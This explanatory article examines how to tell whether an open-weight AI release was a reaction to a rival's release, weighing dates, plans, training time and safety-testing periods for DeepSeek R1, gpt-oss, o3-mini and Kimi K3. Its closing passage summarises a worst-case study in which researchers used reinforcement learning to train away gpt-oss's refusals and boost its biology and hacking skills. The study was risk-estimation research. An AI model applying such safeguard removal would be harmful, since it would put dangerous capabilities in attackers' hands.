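# How to tell whether an open-weight AI release was a response to a rival's release

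## What it means for one release to be a response to another

An AI developer makes an open-weight release when it publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. Competing developers often release models close together, and when one release follows a rival's by a few weeks or months, journalists and analysts tend to describe it as a response. They are then claiming that the earlier release caused the later one, but the order of the dates is also consistent with several other explanations.

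The best-known example began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on a par with o1, a closed model from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. BGR's *OpenAI Releases New 'Open Models' To Rival DeepSeek And Meta* called the move "direct retaliation" for China's progress. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models* asked why a company with a thriving paid business would give models away, and pointed to open competitors, beginning with R1. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that open models complement the company's hosted ones, help organisations that cannot afford proprietary systems, and spread technology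 made in the United States. It does not give DeepSeek as a reason. Companies seldom credit a competitor, so the omission does little to settle whether gpt-oss was a response to R1, and the headlines do little to settle it either.

### Open weights and hosted access

A language model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Training adjusts them until the model gives good output. R1 has 671 billion weights, according to Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*; the larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model privately and train it further. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and the full code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. Many people call such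 models open source, which usually overstates how much developers have released.

The alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software use the model. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again.

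One model can have several launches, and an analyst who compares dates using the wrong one can mistake a release for a response or miss a real response. DeepSeek put R1's weights, website and API online on the same day. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave access to vetted security partners, then widened hosted access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations.

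### What counts as a response

Philosophers often explain the claim that one event caused another in terms of what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives this as the claim that if event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred. Read strictly, that would make gpt-oss a response to R1 only if OpenAI would have published no open model at all without R1. Hardly anyone needs to claim that much. A looser standard fits releases better. A later release is a response if, without the rival's earlier one, it would not have happened or would have differed in openness, content or date.

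Interconnected's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss*, a blog post from the day of OpenAI's release, argues that OpenAI would not have opened gpt-oss the way it did if DeepSeek had not opened R1 the way it did. Its evidence is that the releases are similar: both models have permissive licences and show their full reasoning, and both companies also published some of their tools. But R1 uses the MIT licence, while gpt-oss uses Apache 2.0. The post notes that the Chinese company Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for its Qwen models, so gpt-oss's licence is more like Qwen's than R1's.

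Qwen also exposes a weakness in the counterfactual test. Suppose DeepSeek had kept R1 closed. Alibaba might then have published something comparable by the spring and pushed OpenAI to the same decision. Since gpt-oss would then have come out anyway, the test would indicate no response, even if R1 actually prompted OpenAI's decision. Philosophers call this backup-cause problem preemption (distinct from the competitive pre-emption discussed below). According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led David Lewis, who built the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, to revise it fairly radically.

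For releases, a workable remedy is to state exactly what we are imagining had not happened. It could be the release of R1 alone, or of every open Chinese model in that half-year. *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (Gordon, 2025) describes a "flood" of Chinese models that R1 had set off. *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (Axios, 2025) adds a change of course at Meta, until then a leading American publisher of open models. Including more of these events makes the claim easier to defend but less relevant to two particular releases 197 days apart.

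### Three decisions inside one release

A release involves at least three decisions. The developer decides to build the model, which commits people and computing power for months. It decides whether to publish the weights or only host the model. And it picks a release date. A rival may influence any one of these decisions without affecting the others. For example, OpenAI could have planned a small reasoning model long before R1, decided to publish its weights because of R1, and chosen the August date for unrelated reasons. In that case, only the decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss would be a response to DeepSeek.

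A company may decide to release a model's weights before or after the model is finished. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory that already has a finished model and must choose how to release it. In the earlier work Commey contrasts this with, developers choose openness while the research is still going on. The order matters because if a company commits to open weights before training starts, a rival's release during training comes too late to explain the openness, though it may still affect the release date.

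Timing tends to get the least attention of the three. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing safety frameworks govern whether a developer deploys or withholds a model but do not model when it is released. Yet the date is probably the easiest thing for a competitor to influence, since a developer with a finished model can publish it on short notice. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American companies quickly released products of their own. Taboga notes that this sequence is consistent with laboratories holding finished models in reserve, but that no public evidence confirms they were. If they were holding models in reserve, Kimi K3 may have changed only when those products appeared.

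### Five explanations for the same two dates

In a reaction, which is what most headlines imply, the developer sees the rival's release and changes course. The changed decision must come after the rival's release, so the gap between the two releases must be at least as long as the work the decision required. A few days could be enough to move a release date, but not to build a new model from nothing. A reaction can also delay a release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* points to an economic literature on research races in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind become discouraged. A company whose nearly finished model suddenly looks mediocre may hold it back to improve it.

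One release can also influence another without any rivalry, through technical spillover, when one developer's published methods make another's model easier to build. Along with R1, DeepSeek published a technical report, six smaller models derived from R1, and terms that let anyone train other models on R1's output, a practice known as distillation. A developer with no wish to beat DeepSeek could have used all of this to make a better model sooner. That model would count as a response under the definition, since its content or date would have been different without R1, but it would not be retaliation. Interconnected does not separate the two ideas, writing that DeepSeek pushed OpenAI to be more open and that there is a lot of R1 in gpt-oss. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss using techniques from its internal models, including o3, and a process similar to the one used for o4-mini.

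Spillover, in which a team adopts methods from a rival's release, mainly affects how a model is built. The gap between the two releases should therefore be long enough for the team to study the methods, train with them and test the result. Spillover should also appear in closed models about as often as in open ones, because a better training method is no reason to release the weights.

In a pre-emptive release, a developer publishes because it expects a rival to publish, so the company that is reacting goes first. Its expectation may come from a leak or an announcement, and its decision should date from that news. Such news is often available. Details of gpt-oss were on the internet in the days before its release, according to one of the demonstrations in OpenAI's announcement, and Axios reported rumours that GPT-5, the company's next closed model, was days away. By the definition above,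 a pre-emptive release is not a response to the rival's release, because that release had not yet happened, and the rival's later release may be mistaken for a response to the pre-emptive one.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect this behaviour. It estimates how buyers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, shift between models of different quality, then considers equally capable developers, each with 27 per cent of the market. A developer that moves ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability rises to 46 per cent, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14 per cent. Because the gain from moving ahead is larger than the loss from falling behind, no developer wants to stay level.

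Zhang and colleagues model this as a game between two developers, who decide each month whether to pay for a new version or let the old one age. The developers alternate, never releasing in the same month. If a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of annual market revenue, each follows its rival by one or two months; at 4 to 6 per cent, by five or six. Between 1 and 3 per cent, the game has no stable solution of the kind they look for. A regular gap between two competitors' releases can therefore result from strategy on both sides, even if no single release provoked the next. Actual releases have followed each other more quickly than in the game. Anthropic, which led the marketplace for most of the period, released eight frontier models, and the median one came a week after a rival's. A frontier model takes longer than a week to train, so if rivals influenced those releases at the last moment,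 they influenced the date. Anthropic's models are also closed, so the figure is evidence about racing in general and only indirectly about open-weight releases.

A common cause is a third factor that prompts several developers to release models at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) illustrates the idea with two geysers, a mile apart, that erupt irregularly but almost always together. An observer would suspect a shared underground source before supposing that one geyser sets off the other. For AI developers, the common cause might be a fall in the cost of training or a change in government policy. Both releases should then come after it, their order should mean little, and other developers exposed to it should release models around the same time, including some with no particular rivalry.

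The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for stronger American open-source AI, which may have encouraged OpenAI and other American companies to release open-weight models. DeepSeek had already released R1, so the plan could be an alternative cause of gpt-oss but not a common cause of both releases. If the plan did influence OpenAI, and officials wrote that passage because of DeepSeek, R1 would still have contributed to gpt-oss indirectly.

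The remaining possibility is coincidence, where two developers follow their own schedules and happen to publish close together. In that case, the gaps between their releases should look like those between two unrelated schedules, and any surviving plans should predate the rival's release. Coincidence should be taken more seriously than it usually is, because releases are so frequent. Zhang and colleagues find that for a typical model on the marketplace, rivals of comparable capability arrive more than once every two weeks. Almost any release therefore has a recent predecessor that someone can name as its cause.

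### Why the answer matters

A common argument against restraint is that if one developer keeps a risky model closed, another will publish something similar, so the restraint achieves little. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish what another judged too dangerous to release. Commey assumes that a well-resourced adversary denied one model finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, possibly through a competitor's release. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), or about 39 per cent after one year at Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95 a year. The effect of restraint depends on whether rivals' releases are responses. If rivals would have released their models anyway, restraint only delays the adversary. If releases prompt one another, holding back also removes a prompt, and a rate estimated from years in which developers were responding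 to each other will overstate how quickly substitutes appear. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the risk it adds to what is already available, and warn that small additions can compound over successive releases. A chain of responses could compound risk in this way, even if each release adds only a little to the one before.

### The order of the checks

An analyst can start with the checks that could rule out a response. The first is to date the decisions to build the model, to open its weights and to release it when it came out, as closely as the record allows, and to look for plans that predate the rival's release. The second is to estimate the lead time, which is the shortest period in which the developer could have gone from a given decision to publication. If the gap between the two releases is shorter than that, that decision was not a reaction to the rival's release.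 If a response is still possible, the analyst works out how often releases fall this close together by chance, then looks for policy changes, falling costs and other factors that might have moved both developers. The analyst considers public statements, leaks and court documents after that, because the weight to give an executive's remark about a competitor depends on how plausible a response already was.

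## Dating each decision and finding plans that came first

Developers rarely publish the dates of the decisions behind a release, but their public announcements, code and web pages each limit when they could have made those decisions.

### Five milestones for each model

To track how quickly a capability reaches attackers and defenders, Commey recommends recording four milestones for every model: its announcement, the first hosted access, the publication of its weights, and when a particular kind of user can run it. Anyone asking what caused a release also needs a fifth, earlier milestone, the first sign that the developer planned the model.

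In Commey's examples, the time between announcing a model and releasing its weights was zero for R1, gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 3.1, eleven days for Kimi K3, and 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2. R1 and gpt-oss are therefore 197 days apart whether we compare their announcements or their weight releases. For K3, the number of days before or after a rival's release depends on which of its two dates we use.

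Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 the day it announced the model and promised the full weights by 27 July 2026 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). It released them on 27 July, as Willison noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

Sources give two dates even for the announcement. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, puts it on 17 July. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot's blog index and its post on X both have the date 16 July, and so does the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Time zones are the likely cause, because Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in July. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) contains both dates. The site published the article at 7:43 p.m. Eastern time on 16 July, but the file name of its main screenshot gives 6:37 a.m.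 on 17 July, which fits a computer set to an Asian time zone. A one-day error hardly matters over 197 days, but it can reverse the order of two releases that are a day apart, so a careful record gives the hour and time zone wherever possible.

Suppose someone suggests that K3 was a response to Inkling, an open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Krywko dates Inkling to 15 July.

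| Milestone for Kimi K3 | Date | Distance from Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest related code | 28 October 2025 | 260 days before |
| Announcement and hosted access | 16 July 2026 | 1 day after |
| Weights available to everyone | 27 July 2026 | 12 days after |
| Usable on a customer's own hardware | 27 July 2026 or later, depending on the customer | 12 days or more after |

The relevant gap for a suspected reaction is the time between when the developer could have learned of the rival's release and when it committed to the decision in question. Developers often commit to publishing weights before the day they publish them. Moonshot published its weights twelve days after Inkling's release, but it had already promised them on 16 July, so it had at most a day to see Inkling and decide.

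The same care applies when K3 is the earlier release. A competitor worried about losing customers could have reacted from 16 July, when anyone could try the model, but one that wanted to learn from K3's design generally had to wait for the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves, and Moonshot held back its technical report until the weights came out. However, Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* thanks Moonshot for early access to the weights, which the hosting company used to prepare its own service, so an analyst should not assume that nobody outside Moonshot knew the details before 27 July.

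Moonshot agreed to publish the weights eleven days after announcing the model because the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, had asked for the delay. vLLM (2026) explains that a company launching a model is still changing things at the last minute, and that volunteers who must support it on the same day have to keep up with those changes. The delay therefore gives no reason to think that Moonshot was waiting for a competitor.

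Usable deployment is the hardest milestone to put a date on because the date depends on the user. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, so their customers could use it that day. Running K3 privately was harder. Baseten needed eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips just to hold the weights in memory, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators. LMCache's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to using the model with a caching program, warned that no stable version of vLLM supported K3 yet. The date of usable deployment is weak evidence of when Moonshot made its decisions, but it helps show when K3 could have started taking business from competitors.

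### What digital traces can date

Engineers prepare for a release by writing code, settings and web pages, some of which become public before the model does. Most of these traces can show that something existed by a certain day, but not when work on it began.

Repository commits, the saved changes to a shared body of code, can help show when a developer had part of a model. K3 relies on Kimi Delta Attention, a method that lets a model keep a compact running summary of a long text instead of storing a separate entry for every word. On 28 October 2025, 261 days before K3's announcement, zhiyuan1i (2025) proposed adding the method to vLLM, and the sign-off by lizhiyuan has a Moonshot email address. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi Linear, uses the same method, so the code proves that Moonshot had this component by October 2025 but not that it had decided to build K3 or publish its weights.

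Commit dates can also be wrong. Git, the software most programmers use to record changes, normally takes the date from the author's computer, and the author can change the date to anything. The time when a site such as GitHub received a proposal is harder to fake.

Configuration files, which tell software how to run a model, sometimes include a model's name before its launch, but their dates can be unreliable. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) is a settings file with an "added" date of 27 July and an "updated" date of 25 July. Nobody can update a file before adding it, so somebody probably typed in the planned launch date in advance. The file's wording is a better guide than its "added" date. The description includes the term "pre-release", and the memory requirement is an estimate pending publication of the weights, so those lines were written before 27 July.

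A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. It gives only an earliest date for the model's training, though people sometimes use it to estimate when that training happened. OpenAI released o3-mini, a closed reasoning model, in January 2025, but its cutoff was October 2023, fifteen months earlier. OpenAI launched its first reasoning models in September 2024, as Quartz notes, so dating o3-mini by its cutoff would put it almost a year ahead of its own predecessors. Developers often make a new model by training an old one further, which can leave the cutoff unchanged. A developer may therefore have worked on a model for months after a rival's release, even if the model's cutoff is earlier than that release. It is safer to infer that a developer was still training a model after a rival's release if the model can describe that release in detail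 without searching the web.

Developers usually publish weights with a model card, a document that describes the model and its intended uses. A date on the card may be the day somebody wrote it, the planned launch date or the day of the latest revision. The page that hosts the card can be more useful, but such pages tend to change once the model is out, so an analyst needs a copy saved before then. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on the main site for sharing weights, showed a countdown clock with one day, 20 hours and 49 minutes left, the model's name, the date 27 July and the address where the weights would appear. That is clear evidence of a plan. A repository's creation date is weaker evidence, because a developer can create one privately and open it to the public weeks later.

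### What an earlier plan rules out

To combine these limits into a test, let R be the date of the rival's release, and let a and b be the earliest and latest dates on which the developer could have made a decision. If b is before R, the rival's release did not cause the decision. If a is after R, it may have. If R falls between a and b, the dates don't show which came first.

A documented plan shows the latest date by which a company had made a decision. A rival's later release can't have caused that decision, but it could have led the company to revive an abandoned plan, bring it forward, make it more ambitious, or open a model that it had meant to keep closed. For example, DeepSeek promised in November 2024 to open R1 but did not commit to a date. The next step is to compare the plan with what the company eventually released.

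o3-mini shows how much a plan can explain. OpenAI released it on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1, and *Reasoning in High Gear* observed that the release "followed hard upon" DeepSeek's. Going by those two dates, OpenAI might seem to have rushed the model out. In fact, it had announced o3-mini on 20 December 2024, a month before R1. Geek News Central's *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-Mini Trained To “Think” Before Responding* (2024) reported that safety researchers could apply to test the model that day, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to launch it towards the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and would ship it in about "a couple of weeks". Windows Central's *It's very good* (2025) reproduces the post.

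o3-mini came out exactly fourteen days later. R1 cannot explain why OpenAI built it, and there is no sign that R1 changed the date. On 27 January, Altman praised R1 and added "we will pull up some releases", as The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reported. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* quotes the next sentence of his post, which says OpenAI will mostly continue with its research roadmap. If OpenAI had brought o3-mini forward, we would expect it to have beaten the December schedule, but it came out on the last day of January. OpenAI might have been running late and worked harder to keep the date because of R1, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

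R1 may still have affected who could use the model. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* (2025). Windows Central, writing about the 17 January post, had described free access as uncertain. The change was significant because OpenAI (2025) calls o3-mini the first reasoning model it offered to free users. Three days is ample time to change an access policy, but OpenAI may have been saving the news, and o3-mini was a relatively cheap model that it might always have meant to give away. OpenAI had made the decision by 23 January, but we don't know whether it did so before or after R1's release.

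The case that R1 influenced a change OpenAI made to o3-mini after its launch is stronger. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, reported on 7 February that OpenAI had begun showing users more of the model's reasoning. R1 already showed its reasoning. OpenAI had launched o3-mini without this feature a week earlier, so it probably decided to add it after seeing R1, though the order of events does not prove that R1 was the reason.

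OpenAI's 2023 plan for an open model is a much weaker guide to what came later. On 15 May 2023, The Information (2023) reported that OpenAI was preparing to release an open model. Reuters' *OpenAI readies new open-source AI model* summarised the story, which relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the plan. Reuters did not give the model's name, release date or licence. A longer version of the Reuters text at TechCentral adds that the model was unlikely to compete with GPT, OpenAI's main line of models.

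By July the project had a code name, G3PO, but OpenAI had still announced nothing, according to *OpenAI Steps Up Work on ‘G3PO’ Open-Source LLM to Compete with Meta* (2023). AI Valley, a newsletter summarising The Information's reporting, wrote that OpenAI had planned to release the model two months earlier, and attributed the delay partly to a small team that was busy with an app store. This is a second-hand account of a motive and deserves little weight, but it is consistent with the May report. OpenAI published no open language model in 2023 or 2024. It released gpt-oss 813 days after the first report, and R1 came out in between.

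The 2023 report shows that R1 did not give OpenAI the idea of releasing an open model, and Altman's October 2022 email to the board, quoted in Willison (2026), shows that the idea was older still. Neither document is much evidence about gpt-oss, because the model OpenAI was preparing in 2023 was almost certainly a different one. In April 2025, three months after R1, TechCrunch's *OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming open AI model best in class* (2025) described the company's planned open model as being in "the very early stages". It was also to be a reasoning model, a type that OpenAI had not yet launched in 2023. R1 could have revived the old intention, or OpenAI could have returned to it for its own reasons.

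A plan that predates one rival's release may itself be a response to another's. The Information connected OpenAI's 2023 plan to the growing number of open alternatives to ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2 added to the pressure that July. The plan therefore doesn't show what OpenAI wanted to do before competitors got involved.

The strongest signs that a new release came from an old plan are the same model name, the same team and a series of dated steps with no long gap. o3-mini kept its name throughout, and OpenAI's statements about its release date became more exact over six weeks. The 2023 plan had a code name that never appeared on a product, and a long silence followed.

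### How much weight a plan deserves

Companies sometimes announce products they are not sure they can deliver. A product that arrives long after its announced date, or never, is usually called vaporware. Economists who study product preannouncements point out that an early announcement can benefit a company even then. Customers may put off buying a competitor's product to wait for a better one, and the competitor may give up on a similar project. Since an announcement can be a competitive move, an analyst has to date it and ask what prompted it, as with a release. If OpenAI had first mentioned o3-mini on 21 January 2025, the announcement would have been poor evidence of a plan that predated R1.

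A plan is more convincing if it is specific and if the company would lose something by backing out. A plan that specifies a model, a date and a licence can turn out to be wrong, whereas a plan to release "an open model" at some point will fit almost anything the company later publishes. By 22 July 2026, engineers at vLLM, Nvidia and AMD were preparing software for K3, and selected partners were already testing it. If Moonshot had then kept the weights closed, it would have wasted their work and broken a public promise. OpenAI never announced its plan, so it could abandon it in 2023 without having to explain itself.

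| Plan | Model and date | Terms of access | Cost of backing out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, announced 16 July 2026 | Named; weights by 27 July | Open weights, licence not specified | High: public promise and partners at work | Weights published on time |
| o3-mini, Altman's post of 17 January 2025 | Named; about two weeks | Hosted, through ChatGPT and the API | Fairly high: public promise and finished model | Released on time |
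| OpenAI open model, as TechCrunch reported in April 2025 | Unnamed; early summer | OpenAI was considering a highly permissive licence | Low for these details, which came from unnamed sources | gpt-oss in August, under Apache 2.0 |
| OpenAI open model, as The Information reported in May 2023 | Unnamed; no date | Open source, licence not specified | Very low: one unnamed source | No open model for more than two years |

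Four plans are too few to show how often such plans come true, and they are not a random sample, but they do show how the grading works. If a plan made before the rival's release was specific and committed substantial resources, the rival can explain only the differences between the plan and the result. The rival could still be responsible for nearly everything except the original idea if the plan was vague and committed little.

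When Moonshot promised on 16 July to release K3's weights, it did not name a licence. The terms turned out to be stricter than those for its predecessor, K2, which asked very large commercial users to display the model's name. Under K3's licence, according to Willison, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken more than 20 million dollars in revenue over any twelve months. There is no evidence that a competitor's release influenced these terms. But Moonshot could have changed them at any time up to its 27 July deadline, so the 16 July promise does not show when it settled on them.

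## Checking whether there was time to react

A decision's lead time is the minimum time needed to get from making the decision to publishing the result. If the lead time was longer than the time between when the developer could first have learned of the rival's release and its own publication, the decision was not a reaction to that release. If it was shorter, the decision could have been a reaction, but the dates alone don't show that it was.

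Lead times also help to date decisions that left no documents. Subtracting the lead time from the publication date gives the latest day the developer could have decided. If a model takes at least 57 days to train and comes out on 1 March, the developer must have decided to train it by 3 January. A rival's release on 20 January can't explain that decision, though it may explain why the developer published the weights.

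The estimate should be the shortest time the developer could have needed to react, because an estimate that is too long will rule out reactions that really happened. A developer's usual schedule is a poor guide, since a developer under pressure may use more chips, reuse more of its old work and test less. The safe course is to assume the fastest schedule that the evidence allows.

### What has to happen before a release

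A developer starting from scratch has to gather and filter data and design the model. The model then learns to predict text during a long pretraining run, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests. The developer may also test the model for dangerous abilities, ask outsiders to review those tests, and prepare the files, documentation and software that other people need to run it.

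Adding up these stages overestimates the lead time, because several can overlap. Post-training has to wait for a pretrained model, but testing can begin on an unfinished version, and engineers can write the supporting software during both. Suppose pretraining takes 40 days, post-training 10, testing 15 and packaging 11, for a total of 76 days. If testing begins five days before post-training ends, and packaging happens during testing, the model can be released in 60 days.

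The data and design stages are the hardest to estimate because developers rarely publish how long they took. A company with earlier models can also skip much of the work. DeepSeek built V3, the model underlying R1, with two components it had already proven in V2. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filter that had removed hazardous material from GPT-4o's training data, and extended an existing tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model. For an established developer, it is safest to count these stages as taking almost no time, even though they probably took longer.

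### Turning GPU-hours into days

Training is easier to estimate because some developers publish how much computing they used. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one of the specialised chips that train models. If a run keeps all its chips busy, then

days = GPU-hours / (number of GPUs × 24).

DeepSeek (2024) reports that training V3 used 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Dividing that by 2,048 chips and 24 hours a day gives 56.7 days. This is consistent with the company's other figures. Pretraining took 3.7 days per trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), so all 14.8 trillion tokens took about 55 days.

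| Training run | GPU-hours | GPUs | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | 2,048 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, adapting to longer texts | 119,000 | 2,048 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, post-training | 5,000 | 2,048 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 101,000 | 512 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 41,000 | 512 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, small cluster | 2,100,000 | 1,024 (assumed) | 85.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium cluster | 2,100,000 | 4,096 (assumed) | 21.4 |
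| gpt-oss-120b, large cluster | 2,100,000 | 16,384 (assumed) | 5.3 |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists R1's training time under training costs, in hours on the clock, not GPU-hours. DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for roughly 80 hours to train R1. The paper also gives the second run as "about 4 days", or 96 hours, but the difference is too small to matter here. Both runs relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

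OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one. It does not give the size of the cluster, so the table covers a range of possible sizes. The 2.1 million figure appears under the pretraining heading, so it may leave out post-training.

This uncertainty about cluster size matters little for the gap between R1 and gpt-oss, though it would matter a great deal if the gap were three weeks. The training run would have lasted longer than the 197 days between the two releases only if OpenAI had used fewer than 445 GPUs, and a company of its size had far more than that. OpenAI could have started training gpt-oss after seeing R1 and still had months left for everything else. The lead-time test therefore can't rule out R1 as a cause of any of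 the decisions behind gpt-oss, including the decision to build it.

The formula covers only computing time, and only for the runs a developer chooses to count. DeepSeek leaves earlier research and small-scale experiments out of V3's total. It also tested its methods for R1 on a 30-billion-parameter model before moving to the full-sized one, and the times in the table exclude those trials. V3's post-training looks almost instantaneous partly because DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from an R1-series model, which it had to build first. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3 and repeat work, but other developers may lose time to such failures. A larger cluster shortens the run, though usually by less than the formula implies, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

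### Starting from an existing model

Developers often skip pretraining by building on a model they already have, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 from V3's base model. Training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing their fine-tuning data took about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5 per cent of V3's total. That is 12 days on 512 GPUs, whereas training V3 on them would have taken 227 days.

A more recent project divided its computing time differently among the stages of training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages, which its developers built by continuing the pretraining of an existing model. The published stages add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, which is 35 days on 64 chips or just over four days on 512. Continued pretraining took most of that. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, took about 17,000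 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement learning run behind the released model took only 763. This total, too, omits tests, retries and discarded runs, so the whole project must have lasted longer.

A developer with a suitable base model may be able to produce a noticeably different one in a few weeks, compared with several months from scratch. When a release comes soon after a rival's, it therefore helps to check whether the model is new or an update. *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* reports that Alibaba published new versions of its Qwen3 model in July 2025, less than two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K2. Alibaba was updating a model it had already trained, so the short gap does not rule out training after K2's release. But the schedule would have been tight, and it is at least as likely that the work was already well under way and K2 affected only the release date, if anything.

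### How long safety testing takes

The best-known figure for safety testing is the six months that OpenAI (2023) says it spent making GPT-4 safer and better aligned. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. According to *GPT-4*, a reference page on the model, the GPT-4 paper gives eight months, a count that includes both August and March.

OpenAI spent much of those six months changing the model. Its *GPT-4 System Card* describes repeated rounds in which testers looked for problems and engineers tried to fix them. More than 50 outside experts took part, and OpenAI began recruiting them in the month training ended. It also fine-tuned the model to be more helpful during this period. OpenAI chose to spend six months on these overlapping jobs, so that figure isn't a reliable minimum for the time between training and release of a later model.

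By April 2025, OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week. The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because the GPT-4 period included repairs and the 2025 figure covers only the time evaluators were given. Even so, it shows that OpenAI was willing to release a model after a few days of testing by these evaluators, which is what matters when estimating the minimum time needed to react.

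Outside testers described the same pressure in 2026. Some told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks before a release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). They often have to share one connection to the model and soon reach its limit on requests, so they can't make up for a short period by running more tests at once. Outside access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of disclosed access periods, miclchen points out that an evaluator who gets access seven days before launch does not necessarily have seven days to evaluate.

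Governments have not set a firm minimum either. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal from November, suggests that a developer should file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait a fixed period before using that version internally for anything but safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule is meant to improve safety, but it would also help date releases, since it would create a known minimum and a record of when each version existed.

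Without such a rule, an analyst estimating a minimum lead time in 2026 can't safely assume that safety testing takes more than a few days. Even a few days may be too much to assume for a developer that doesn't publish safety tests.

### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away, so publishing weights calls for a kind of testing that is less necessary for hosted models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone did this. They simulated an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

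They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training covered web browsing and specialist data, including laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors. The cybersecurity training used 264 hacking puzzles, which the model worked through with a command line and a browser.

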